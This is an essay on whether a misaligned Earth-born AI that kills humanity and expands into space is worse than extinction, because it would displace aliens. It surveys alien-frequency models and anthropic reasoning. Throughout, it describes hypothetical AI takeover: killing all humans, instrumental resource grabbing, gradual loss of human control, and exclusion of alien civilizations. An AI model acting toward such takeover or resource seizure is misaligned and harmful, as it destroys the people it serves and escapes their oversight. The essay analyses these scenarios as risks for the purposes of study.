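# Would a misaligned AI from Earth be worse than the aliens it displaces?

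## The argument and the outcomes it compares

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills off humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. People who study such events often count the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths. Much of that future may lie in space, since a civilization that can travel between stars could eventually use the matter and energy of many galaxies. One catastrophe that kills everyone may therefore be worse than another because of what happens afterwards, far from Earth.

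Suppose a pandemic kills every human. This would be open extinction, meaning the end of humanity by a cause that leaves nothing behind to settle space. A misaligned AI is an AI system from Earth that humans can no longer correct and that pursues goals its makers would reject on reflection. Suppose such an AI kills everyone instead, then sends probes to other stars and uses whatever they reach for its own goals. The human deaths are the same in both cases, but the AI also takes the surrounding galaxies, which the pandemic would have left free for anyone else who might come.

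Work on catastrophic risk often overlooks this difference. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) describes a prevailing approach that tries to avoid "roughly zero-value futures", which he says include both human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Grouping the two is reasonable if the AI's future is worth nothing and nobody else would have done anything worthwhile with the space. Some writers think that alien civilizations would have, and that AI takeover is therefore worse than extinction.

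### Who might use the space

The reachable universe, which is the space at stake, consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving Earth could ever reach as space expands. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue against building superintelligent AI any time soon, estimate that a disaster on Earth could affect at most roughly a few billion galaxies. The estimate appears in *Losing the Future*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any part of the reachable universe could end up with one of four users.

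- Humans and their chosen successors. The successors might be digital minds or something stranger, provided that people picked them on purpose.
- Nobody. The stars burn and no one does anything with them.
- Aliens who arrive from elsewhere, or machines that those aliens built and endorse.
- The misaligned AI.

Open extinction leaves the region to aliens or to nobody, while the AI catastrophe leaves it to the AI. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth later, but the argument does not depend on this. We can rank the two outcomes without knowing how good a human future would have been, but we need to know how much of the region aliens would have reached and how their use of it compares with the AI's.

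In the comments under *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the [sic] relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, a contributor to the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, described a simplified case with one technologically advanced civilization per hundred galaxies, each able to reach its own hundred and those of its neighbours. A rogue AI that can defeat humanity can probably also reach nearby galaxies, so it takes Earth's hundred, turns them into paperclips or something equally worthless, and keeps the neighbours out. If a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster destroys humanity instead, a neighbour may eventually arrive and do something of value with Earth's hundred galaxies. The contributor concedes that the point matters less if civilizations are so rare that none could ever reach Earth's region.

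### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. If no settlers came from Earth, aliens would eventually settle much of the region that Earth-born settlers could have taken.
2. A misaligned AI that destroyed humanity would expand through that region.
3. The AI would keep aliens out of what it took.
4. Aliens would have made something better of the region than the AI does.

Conclusion: a misaligned AI does a harm that open extinction does not.

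That harm is called displacement. An AI displaces aliens when it takes resources they would otherwise have used, whether or not it kills any living alien. It could displace a civilization that never learns Earth existed, or one whose ancestors are still single cells when its probes go past.

If any of the premises fails, the harm disappears. With no aliens in range, the AI displaces nobody, and an AI that destroys humanity and then breaks down leaves the galaxies as open to aliens as a pandemic would. Otherwise, the size of the loss depends on how much space aliens would settle, how far the AI would spread and how firmly it would hold its borders. But if the aliens' civilizations would hold more misery than anything else, and the AI's would not, keeping the aliens out would be a benefit, and the pandemic would be the worse catastrophe for everyone outside Earth.

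If the AI's galaxies are worth nothing, however, an alien civilization does better even if its good lives only modestly outweigh its bad ones. The aliens need not be kind or resemble people for this to hold.

### Where the argument has appeared

The main text of the EA Forum post outlines the whole argument in a few paragraphs. A rogue AI would probably have an interest in keeping the resources around Earth for itself, so alien colonization is unlikely after an AI catastrophe. It remains relatively likely after a biotechnology or nanotechnology disaster. The contributor also thinks there is a decent chance that alien values would overlap with human ones, because humans value things like fun and learning for evolutionary reasons that might apply to other species too. The contributor says only that this "weakly suggests" the overlap, which seems right for an inference from one example. The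 argument implies that people should put more effort into preventing the catastrophes that would shut aliens out. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, another EA Forum post, rests on the more general idea that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how humans go extinct.

In a 2022 essay, Soares compared how well the future would go under different kinds of minds. He guessed that a region of space run by a randomly chosen alien species would be far better than an empty one or one run by the sort of AI people are likely to build first, but far worse than one that humanity shaped with the help of well-aimed superintelligence. He gave rough odds for these guesses and warned readers not to rely on them. He was arguing that humanity should not destroy itself and hope that aliens make good use of the galaxies. But his ranking includes the premise that aliens would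 do better than the AI, and anyone who accepts it along with the other three premises has to accept the conclusion.

A year later Soares wrote a parable, in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), that put aliens among the victims. In it, some engineers training an AI reassure one another. One is pleased to conclude that its goals will surely be complex, because he values complexity. The AI becomes superintelligent, burns every human for fuel, strips hydrogen from the sun and spreads at close to the speed of light, tearing apart other stars, including some that young civilizations orbit. "The fledgling aliens and all the alien children are burned to death too." The AI uses what it has taken to build galaxies full of intricate puppet shows, which nobody watches because nobody is left who can experience anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reprint the parable, lightly edited, in *Why don't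 you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their book's supplement.

The parable is a reply to people who think that complex goals would make an AI's future worthwhile. It does not compare the AI with a pandemic. It combines two harms: the killing of aliens who are alive when the AI arrives, and the loss of stars that aliens would have used later. The killing makes the scene vivid, but the premises above require only the loss of stars. In a footnote to the 2023 post, Soares limits this loss to the likely sphere of influence of Earth-originated life, which he puts at about a billion light-years. He says that aliens beyond it may do well with their own parts of the universe whatever happens here.

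Maxime Riché has since made the comparison explicit in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* (2025), part of a series on what alien civilizations imply for people who want to improve the long-term future. Riché considers three outcomes: humanity founds an aligned space-faring civilization, valued at 1; it founds a misaligned one, valued at 0; or it founds none, and aliens take the space. If the aliens produce anything good, the third outcome is worth more than 0 and the misaligned AI ranks last. The AI's future can rank last without being bad in itself, because Riché compares it with what aliens would have done in its place, rather than with empty space as is usual.

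### Why very different goals give an AI reason to expand

The case for expecting a misaligned AI to expand rests on instrumental goals, the things an agent wants because they help it get something else. Matter and energy help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to make titanium cubes or calculate digits of pi can do more of either with two stars than with one. Even an AI whose goal needs only one planet may have reason to take others, as insurance against accidents or to stop a rival from emerging nearby. It could do all this without disliking anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all the sentient life that came from Earth. Aliens would be in much the same position if the AI were indifferent to them.

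Decent goals give the same reason to expand. One of the engineers in the parable remarks that humans would also look monomaniacal to a titanium-cube maximizer, because they would turn galaxy after galaxy into flourishing civilizations and never use one for cubes. So expansion is not a sign of bad values, and unless an AI's values are unusual, knowing them doesn't help much in predicting whether it would expand.

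This is a tendency, though, and AI catastrophes could take many forms. A commenter under the EA Forum post broadly accepted the argument but thought many AI catastrophes "quite compatible" with later alien settlement. In the familiar story, a single superintelligent agent kills everyone and then expands for instrumental reasons. Other accounts have no such agent, and it is hard to tell whether they would end with anything that obstructs aliens. The commenter gave significant credence to resource acquisition but would not assign a probability above 90 percent to any feature of a world after an AI catastrophe.

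Riché adds some reasons why an AI might destroy humanity without going on to settle space. Destroying humanity takes less capability than destroying it and surviving the result, so AI systems may become able to do the first before the second. Developers may also train systems not to care about their own survival or the long run, and some of that training could persist in a system that is misaligned in other ways. The argument is about misaligned AIs that spread. An AI that kills everyone and then fails leaves nothing behind to settle space, so it belongs with the pandemic in this comparison.

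### Cosmopolitan value

If only human lives have value, the pandemic and the AI are equally bad, since neither leaves any humans. Displacing aliens is a loss only if aliens matter, so the argument depends on cosmopolitan value, which does not depend on species or origin. On this view, strange alien lives can matter as much as human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a strong version of it, writing in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like humanity's.

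The AI is also a strange mind with its own aims, but a cosmopolitan need not extend this generosity to it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, has asked whether it would be so bad for AIs to kill humans and succeed them. *Cosmopolitan value*, an article from the AI alignment reference site Arbital, argues that a cosmopolitan can welcome an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings who enjoy their daily lives in ways no human would understand, and still object to a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. The objection is to what the maximizer does with the galaxies, not to what it is made of.

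A cosmopolitan can still prefer some value systems to others, and does not have to average them all. In his 2022 essay, Soares imagines a species of ant-people about to wipe out some harmless, less advanced creatures he calls Fuzzies. A cosmopolitan cares about both species and would bargain for the Fuzzies' safety. The ant-people's indifference to the Fuzzies is no reason for the cosmopolitan to care less about them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar "cosmic paradox of tolerance". Most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and if one of those gets a head start, it is likely to use up its region in a way that leaves no room for any other civilization, cosmopolitan or not. Someone who wants a varied universe therefore has reason not to hand it over to such a mind.

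This may not settle the question, because "cosmopolitan values" can be read in at least two ways. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, complained in the comments under Soares's 2023 post that it was fairly unclear what Soares meant by the term, and that the ambiguity hid most of the substance of the disagreement. Soares treats cosmopolitanism as a human value that happens to extend to everyone, much as a citizen can sincerely reject nationalism, and by that standard he expects most alien futures to fall well short of a good human one. A commenter on Riché's essay describes a more symmetrical reading, in which if you value a thing only because humans value it, then to be impartial you should also value what aliens value only because their species does. That reading makes alien settlement look nearly as good as human settlement, but it also makes it harder to explain why an AI's goals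 should count for nothing, unless the AI has no experiences or lacks something else that aliens have.

### Humans would displace aliens too

A friendly human civilization that spread through the same galaxies would also take resources that aliens would otherwise have used. Soares expects it to spare inhabited systems and trade with its neighbours, but the aliens would still lose the empty galaxies it settled first. In 2022 he guessed, with little confidence, that most aliens would not be happy to meet humanity, and he wondered how many would have given up a significant number of galaxies to have paved over Earth before humans developed.

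If taking the space is wrong in itself, it is wrong for humans as well as for the AI. Soares does not think it is. He says that if humanity's region turned out three times as large and rich as an alien neighbour's, humanity probably should not give away a third of its stars to make the shares equal, because he expects humans to do more with them even by cosmopolitan standards. The complaint against the AI therefore has to be about what replaces the aliens. Their loss of space may be worth it if the replacement is a flourishing civilization, but not if it is a galaxy of puppet shows that no one watches.

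The same reasoning makes humans settling space less important than it usually seems. Under what Riché calls the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, other civilizations would recover most of the resources humanity would have used and produce about as much value with them, so the universe would lose little if humanity never left Earth. Riché describes the figure for how closely the value they produce would match humanity's as a speculative guess.

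## How much of the space aliens would otherwise settle

The argument's first premise is that aliens would eventually settle much of the space that settlers from Earth would have taken. The recovered share, *q*, is the fraction of that space aliens would eventually reach if no settlers came from Earth. Suppose a misaligned AI would take a thousand galaxies, but if a pandemic wiped out humanity first, aliens would eventually reach six hundred of them. Then *q* is 0.6. The AI displaces aliens from six hundred galaxies, and the other four hundred would have remained unsettled without it.

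Settlers from Earth can displace aliens only from galaxies that they reach before the aliens do. The number of galaxies aliens lose this way is largest when aliens are neither very common nor very rare. If aliens are common, they would settle nearly all of Earth's territory if no one from Earth did, but that territory would be small because aliens would reach the surrounding galaxies first. If aliens are very rare, Earth's territory would be huge, but they would otherwise settle almost none of it.

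Nobody can observe *q*, because it compares two futures, at most one of which will happen, and the relevant events probably lie hundreds of millions or billions of years ahead. Astronomers have no confirmed alien civilization from which to judge how common they are. The emptiness of our own neighbourhood is hard to interpret, since humans might never have evolved here if aliens had settled it early. Researchers therefore estimate how often expanding civilizations appear and how fast they spread, then simulate who would reach each region with and without settlers from Earth.

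### Hanson's model of expanding civilizations

Much of the recent work starts from a model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). In this model, expanding civilizations appear at random places, spread in every direction at the same speed, visibly change what they settle, and stop only where they meet one another. The model has three unknowns: how steeply the chance of such a civilization appearing rises with time, how often they appear overall, and how fast they spread.

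The steepness depends on the number of "hard steps" in evolution, which are transitions so unlikely that each would, on average, take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. If a planet needs *n* hard steps, its chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

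Earth's history gives a rough estimate of *n*, the number of hard steps. On planets that complete every hard step, each step takes about the same time on average, even if some are much harder than others, and the time left at the end averages about the same too. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion years of it remain, which suggests about four hard steps. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and three to twelve as the plausible range.

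These numbers make humanity look surprisingly early. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. Under the power law, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has roughly a million times the chance of completing six hard steps. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" calculates that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. The paper explains our early arrival by proposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, which would prevent species like ours from appearing later on long-lived planets.

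Hanson and colleagues also use humanity's date to estimate the overall rate at which expanding civilizations appear. They assume that humans have some chance of founding one within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of where and when such civilizations begin. They can then treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as one random draw from the starting dates. They say it counts even if humans never expand, much as someone on a strange planet can judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without jumping. If the assumptions hold, one draw is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two.

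The estimate of expansion speed is based on astronomers having seen no expanding civilizations. Slow civilizations would be visible long before they arrived, and many would look large in our sky. The settlers of a fast civilization follow close behind its light, so few observers see it coming. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) gives a formula for the size of this effect. Of the expanding civilizations whose light could have reached us by now, the fraction whose settlers could not have reached us is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light. This is 88 percent at half the speed of light and 27 percent at nine-tenths. Seeing none is therefore less surprising if expansion is fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanding civilizations, if they exist, spread very fast.

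With all three unknowns estimated, the model gives these results:

- Expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe.
- Each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.
- Humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

The second result implies that neighbouring civilizations should start out roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart. These are the widths of cube-shaped territories containing 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, given the paper's count of about 70 million galaxies in a cube one gigaparsec (3.3 billion light-years) on a side. Soares has likewise reasoned that the nearest aliens are over 100 million light-years away. The simplified case from the EA Forum, with one civilization per hundred galaxies, is far more crowded. If expanding civilizations were that common, one would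 almost certainly have reached us already.

On these figures, *q* is close to 1. Neighbouring aliens should arrive within a couple of billion years, and only other aliens would stop them from expanding, so aliens would settle nearly all the space humanity left unclaimed.

But the result depends on expansion being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of the framework but questions this assumption. It argues that an empty-looking sky is evidence against civilizations that visibly harness whole galaxies, but does not rule out machines that spread quietly. Hanson and colleagues also allow that the changes aliens make could be subtle, in which case expansion could be slower, and astronomers should look for long circular arcs in the sky where alien territories end. Quiet expansion weakens the case for very fast settlers, but it does not make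 *q* small, since a quiet civilization still occupies space.

### Reasoning from one's own existence

The model treats humanity as a typical draw from a larger population. Anthropics, the study of what people should infer from their own existence, deals with whether this is legitimate and which population to use. The answers make an enormous difference to *q*.

In a 2019 illustration, Lukas Finnveden compared three hypotheses, in which civilizations appear once per 10¹⁰ stars, once per 10²⁰ or once per 10³⁰. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. On the first hypothesis, there should be about a trillion civilizations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now, so the empty sky rules it out. On the second, there should be about a hundred, which might all be too far away or too recent to have reached us. On the third, we are almost certainly alone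 in the observable universe. The empty sky does little to help us choose between the last two.

Our existence might help us decide between the second and third hypotheses. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. In a large enough universe, there are 10¹⁰ times as many civilizations like ours on the second hypothesis as on the third, so someone who uses SIA and starts out undecided should become almost certain of the second. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers in a chosen reference class. If that class contains only people exactly like us, our existence favours neither hypothesis, because a large enough universe contains at least one such person on both.

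A broader reference class, such as every civilization that has not yet expanded, lets us infer more. SSA then favours hypotheses on which humanity is typical of that class, however many members it has, so how early humanity appeared becomes relevant.

### Finnveden's calculation

Finnveden used this reasoning to estimate the recovered share. He started with a very wide range for how often a habitable planet produces a civilization that travels between galaxies, then narrowed it using the evidence from the empty sky. By his count, a civilization from any of about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ Earth-like planets could have reached us by now, but none has. This makes it very unlikely that more than about one planet in 10¹⁵ produces such a civilization. Applying SIA raises the estimate, because it favors civilizations being as common as the empty sky allows. Together, these two considerations leave a narrow range,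 with a median of about four planets in 10¹⁷.

For each frequency in the range, he simulated a sphere of space with a radius of 40 billion light-years, from the Big Bang until planet formation had almost stopped. Civilizations appeared at random and spread at 80 percent of the speed of light. He then compared when aliens reached each region with when probes leaving Earth now would arrive, and assumed that whoever came first kept the region.

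On average, aliens have already taken about 95 percent of the reachable universe by the time Earth-born settlers arrive, leaving the settlers 5 percent. According to the summary of the work, if nobody came from Earth, aliens would eventually reach about 70 percent of that remainder and the rest would stay empty. Earth-born settlers therefore displace aliens from 70 percent of 5 percent, or about 3.5 percent of the reachable universe. The detailed results give 64 percent instead of 70, which lowers the figure to 3.2 percent.

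So *q* is about two-thirds, but the aliens as a whole lose little. They would hold about 98.5 percent of the reachable universe after open extinction, and about 95 percent if an AI from Earth expanded. That 3.5 percent is still about 100 million galaxies if the reachable universe contains three billion.

These averages combine very different cases. At the median frequency of aliens, Earth-born settlers get only 0.5 percent of the space within their reach, and aliens would eventually have taken almost all of that 0.5 percent. The average share is 5 percent because, in less likely cases, aliens are scarce and Earth gets far more.

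The recovered share changes only moderately under different assumptions. It rises to 73 percent if intelligent life generally takes longer to evolve than it did on Earth, and falls to 51 percent if probes cannot stop to regain speed. When Finnveden varied both when planets form and how long civilizations take to evolve, the share ranged from 49 to 81 percent. In a comment on the forum post presenting the work, he said he was willing to believe that the average was between 30 and 95 percent. He was less confident about the absolute number of civilizations, and said it was uncertain whether intergalactic settlement is possible.

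The assumed travel speed doesn't affect the share of space that aliens would otherwise settle, as long as probes can keep regaining that speed. If travel is faster, settlers from more alien planets could have reached us by now, so the empty sky implies that civilizations appear less often. But each civilization can also reach more space, and the two effects cancel.

### Why SIA gives a half-full universe

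The philosopher Toby Ord asked the physicist S. Jay Olson how SIA would change Olson's earlier conclusions, and Olson then applied it to expanding civilizations in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020). Their joint paper shows why the answer depends so little on the details.

Let *x* be the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached a given place by now. The chance that the place is still empty is then e⁻ˣ. Under SIA, each hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of civilizations that find themselves, as we do, in an empty region today. That number is the rate at which human-stage civilizations appear, multiplied by e⁻ˣ. Olson and Ord start with no view about the rate, so they treat every order of magnitude as equally plausible. Their equations then give *x* a probability density of e⁻ˣ. The fraction of the universe still empty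 today is therefore equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, with an average of one half.

This estimate holds across a wide range of assumptions about how fast civilizations expand and how likely they are to expand. It is close to Hanson's 40 to 50 percent, though the method is different. Few observers like us would find their region empty if civilizations were much more common, and few observers like us would exist if civilizations were much rarer.

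SIA also gives reason for pessimism about expansion. More civilizations like ours can arise if few of them expand, or if they expand slowly, because space then stays unclaimed for longer. Olson and Ord find that under SIA, one should divide one's initial probability for each value of the chance of expanding by that chance, and one's initial probability for each speed by the cube of that speed, then rescale. For example, someone who initially thinks expansion is equally likely to happen at a tenth or nine-tenths of the speed of light should become about 99.9 percent sure of the slower speed. A perfect survey of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would undo the shift toward slower speeds, but not the shift toward a lower chance of expanding.

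The pessimism applies to every obstacle that all such civilizations face. An obstacle that stops humans from expanding but lets their AI expand instead does not count, since the AI would still fill the space. So someone who uses SIA to show that aliens would recover the space should also lower their estimate of how likely anything from Earth, including a misaligned AI, is to take it. That makes displacement less likely, but it does not change *q* in the cases where an AI does expand.

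This inference is strong and rests on little evidence, which may seem a reason to distrust SIA. Olson and Ord acknowledge reasons to be sceptical of SIA, as of every rival approach. As a test, they propose that if very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, either their model or their use of SIA must be flawed.

### Cook's results under different assumptions

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk report, extends Hanson's model and compares these approaches directly. Cook allows for uncertainty about the number and difficulty of hard steps, the habitability of the early universe, the longest time any planet stays habitable, and the speed of expansion. He runs the calculation from three starting points, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily civilizations arise.

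Under SIA, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 percent from all three starting points. Under SSA, it is 64, 85 and 92 percent from the three starting points when the reference class includes civilizations that have not yet expanded. Cook says that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use this version of SSA, but he could not replicate their finding that other expanding civilizations exist, and he suggests that their paper may contain an error.

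The two sides also explain differently why humans appeared so early. Hanson's explanation is that expanding civilizations cut short the time available for advanced life to arise on long-lived planets. But humanity's timing could also be typical because those planets were never suitable for advanced life, in which case no deadline is needed to explain it. Most of these planets orbit red dwarfs, small dim stars that can last for trillions of years. A planet must orbit a red dwarf closely to stay warm, which may leave one side permanently facing the star and expose the surface to flares. Cook's starting assumptions already favor the view that such planets are unsuitable, and the calculation strengthens it.

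Hanson and colleagues reply that these objections assume advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of the problems. Cook finds that if we are certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life, SSA also makes it likely that other expanding civilizations lie in our future. Evidence about red dwarfs could therefore change *q* from near zero to near one for someone who uses SSA, while someone who uses SIA expects other expanding civilizations either way.

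Cook prefers anthropic decision theory, developed by Stuart Armstrong. In a large enough universe, many exact copies of a person may face the same choice, and they will all choose alike. Under the theory, the person counts the effects of all the copies' choices and does not adjust the probabilities of possible worlds. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of welfare, should therefore give more weight in decisions to worlds that contain more copies and to worlds where each copy's civilization gets more space. A total utilitarian should thus act as if other expanding civilizations almost certainly exist. An average utilitarian, who cares about welfare per individual, should usually act as if they do not, unless trade with them would be very profitable.

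Weighting possible worlds by space as well as by copies of us favours a less crowded universe. Cook describes a world that fits SIA especially well, with about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe. Even if it expanded at the speed of light, a civilization from Earth would control only about 0.1 percent of the region it could influence. In a world that deserves heavy weight in a total utilitarian's decisions, there are only about 150 such civilizations, and one from Earth would control 31 percent. Displacement is possible in both worlds, but it involves far more space in the second.

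### The case that nobody else is there

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, 2018) makes the main opposing case. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars and the absence of any sign of aliens. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying factors such as how many stars have suitable planets and how often life begins on them. Using a single best guess for each factor can easily give a large answer, but it ignores that the chance of life beginning on a suitable planet is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude.

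The average number of civilizations can be large even if we are probably alone. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the observable universe contains a million civilizations, and a nine in ten chance that it contains only ours. The average is then over 100,000. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying ranges of possible values instead of single guesses. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk report, they find a 38 percent chance that fewer than one civilization currently exists in the observable universe, before counting our failure to observe aliens as evidence. They do not treat our own existence as evidence that life is common. If they are right not to, there is a substantial chance that an AI from Earth would displace no aliens.

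People who have thought carefully about the question disagree widely. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a 2025 essay by Maxime Riché, quotes an exchange between MacAskill and Ord. MacAskill suggested that one could reasonably assign a 90 percent chance to aliens settling the solar systems that humans would have settled. Ord thought it more likely that we are alone in the region we could affect, though he called the presence of aliens "quite a plausible possibility".

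Even a moderate chance that Earth is alone can greatly reduce *q*, because Earth would take far more space in that case. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that Earth is alone and would take the whole reachable universe. Otherwise, aliens are common, Earth would take 5 percent, and aliens would recover 90 percent of that. The simple average of zero and 90 percent is 45 percent. But Earth would take 52.5 percent of the reachable universe on average, and aliens would have recovered only 2.25 percent of the reachable universe, so *q* is about 4 percent. This is the relevant figure for anyone who cares about the total amount of space.

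The estimate depends heavily on whether copies are counted. If a decision counts once for every copy of the decision-maker, the case where space is crowded with civilizations gets more weight, because it contains more civilizations like ours. This can offset each one getting less space.

### Riché's estimate

The first half of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is that others would recover most of humanity's resources. In his essay, Riché calls this the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis. He frames it as something people should assume when making decisions, so whether it holds depends partly on their decision theory.

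In a later post, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Riché quantifies the hypothesis using existing results rather than a new simulation. His conservative estimate of 64 percent is Finnveden's figure. His best guess of 84 percent comes from measuring areas on Cook's charts, after an estimate by eye gave about 82 percent. The table shows how the recovered share depends on what people count when they make decisions.

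| What the decision-maker counts | From Finnveden's model | From Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Own effects only, ignoring copies | at most 1% | at most 50% |
| Exact copies, weighted by the resources their descendants get | 64% | 84% |
| Exact copies, each counted equally (equivalent to SIA) | probably slightly above 64% | 90% |

The top row fits causal decision theory, in which a person considers only the effects of their own act. The other rows use a weak form of evidential decision theory, in which the person also considers what the act indicates about their exact copies. The 84 percent in the post's title depends on which decision theory is used. Riché says the hypothesis is mostly incorrect for someone who ignores copies.

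Riché argues that people who are unsure which decision theory is right may still need to act as if copies count. If there are a vast number of copies, the stakes on the evidential view far exceed those on the causal view, so even modest credence in the evidential view could settle the decision. He concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. The argument also requires comparing stakes between two theories that disagree about what a person's choice affects, and someone who finds the evidential view implausible has little reason to let it decide the matter merely because more would be at stake if it were true.

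For someone who accepts SIA or counts copies in this way, the evidence seems to support a recovered share between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The models share many assumptions, though, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. For someone who does neither, the share could be almost nothing, and even the generous upper limit from Cook's model is one half. More precise simulations would not close this gap, because most of it comes from disagreement about anthropics and decisions.

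All these figures include space that goes to any expanding civilization from elsewhere, even an alien-built misaligned AI (one that escaped its makers' control and settles space in their place). *q* measures how much space others would use, whatever they are like.

Aliens might also arrive too late to make full use of what they recover. Riché guesses that their delay, compared with when Earth's settlers would arrive, could range from nothing near a border to 40 billion years or more. If usable energy comes mainly from stars, much of it could have burned away by then, although red dwarfs would still be shining. If it comes mostly from free hydrogen, dark matter or dark energy, the delay may waste much less. Riché roughly adjusts for this decay, which lowers the 84 percent to about 79 percent, but he calls the guesses behind the adjustment speculative.

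## What an expanding AI would do to aliens, and who would be harmed

An AI displaces aliens only if it spreads through space they would otherwise have settled and then keeps them out, and either step could fail.

### Catastrophes that may not end in expansion

An AI might kill everyone and then break down. AI systems run on chips and power stations that people build and repair, and a system that killed those people before it had machines to replace them would eventually stop working. An AI that planned ahead would wait until it had those machines. So this outcome is most likely with a system that doesn't plan for its own future, such as one that releases a pathogen while pursuing some short-term task.

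A commenter on the EA Forum post about alien colonization guessed, from intuition, that notably fewer AIs could conquer space than could end human civilization. The poster replied with the case of one civilization per hundred galaxies, which assumes that an AI able to defeat humanity can probably spread too. That assumption is fair for an AI that wins control of Earth and runs an industrial economy without people, since it would have most of what it needs to launch probes, but it is much weaker for an AI that only kills people.

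Humans could also lose control gradually, if companies and governments handed more and more decisions to systems that each pursue some measurable target, until nobody could take the decisions back. Such a world might still expand into space, even though no single goal would guide it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers what happens if several AIs hold power and only some of them want rapid industrial growth. The growth happens anyway, unless the AIs coordinate or some of them fight to stop it. Similarly, if only one faction in ten sends out space probes, that faction still ends up with the galaxies. A gradual loss of control therefore leaves space unclaimed only if it ends in collapse or very long-lasting restraint.

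Some goals can be achieved in little space. An AI might want only to keep one number in its own memory as high as possible, or to keep Earth exactly as it is. Redwood Research mentions AIs that dislike change or don't care about fast growth. A very impatient AI might also ignore other galaxies, since Andromeda, the nearest large one, is about 2.5 million light-years away. These AIs could still take nearby stars to protect against accidents and rivals, but a millionth galaxy would add much less protection than a second. If the AI stopped at the Milky Way, aliens would lose one galaxy out of perhaps a few billion.

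However, this requires all of the AI's goals to be local. If it had many local desires and one slight desire for more of something, it could still send probes to every galaxy within reach to satisfy that slight desire, because it wouldn't want those galaxies for anything else.

The contributor had trouble thinking of any AI catastrophe that would leave room for aliens and asked a sceptical commenter for examples. The commenter declined to put more than 90 percent probability on any feature of the world after such a catastrophe. The commenter argued that AI capable of causing one did not yet exist, so a real catastrophe would probably have properties that nobody had anticipated. Even a single expanding superintelligence, the commenter added, might run into a more powerful alien civilization or bargain with one. The contributor called the reply reasonable.

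The limit applies to each premise separately. Someone who assigns a 90 percent probability to expansion, and 90 percent to exclusion if the AI expands, should assign 81 percent to both together. Someone who assigns 60 percent to each should assign 36 percent to both. These reductions matter, but they are small compared with the disagreement about *q*, with estimates ranging from almost zero to 90 percent.

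The commenter who guessed that fewer AIs could conquer space than end human civilization also noted that astronomers see no alien-built AI spreading through space, and that nothing has stopped humans from building their own. This may be slight evidence that expanding AIs are rare, and so that humans will not build one either. The evidence is very slight if such AIs travel at close to the speed of light, because few observers would see one before it reached them.

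### Meeting a mature civilization

Suppose the AI spreads and, after hundreds of millions of years, its probes meet a civilization expanding towards it. The outcome depends on whether attack or defence is easier between galaxies. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of this question. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light-years apart, in which nothing travels faster than light. Each galaxy belongs to a civilization that uses all the energy of its stars and has nothing useful left to invent.

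The attacker could fire lasers. A whole galaxy of stars might power a beam of 10³⁵ watts, and it takes about 10³² joules to blow Earth apart, so the beam would need about a millisecond. Wiblin says a few microseconds, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The target gets no warning, since the first light to arrive is the beam itself. But the attacker has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can predict where a star will be by then, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in an enormous volume of space.

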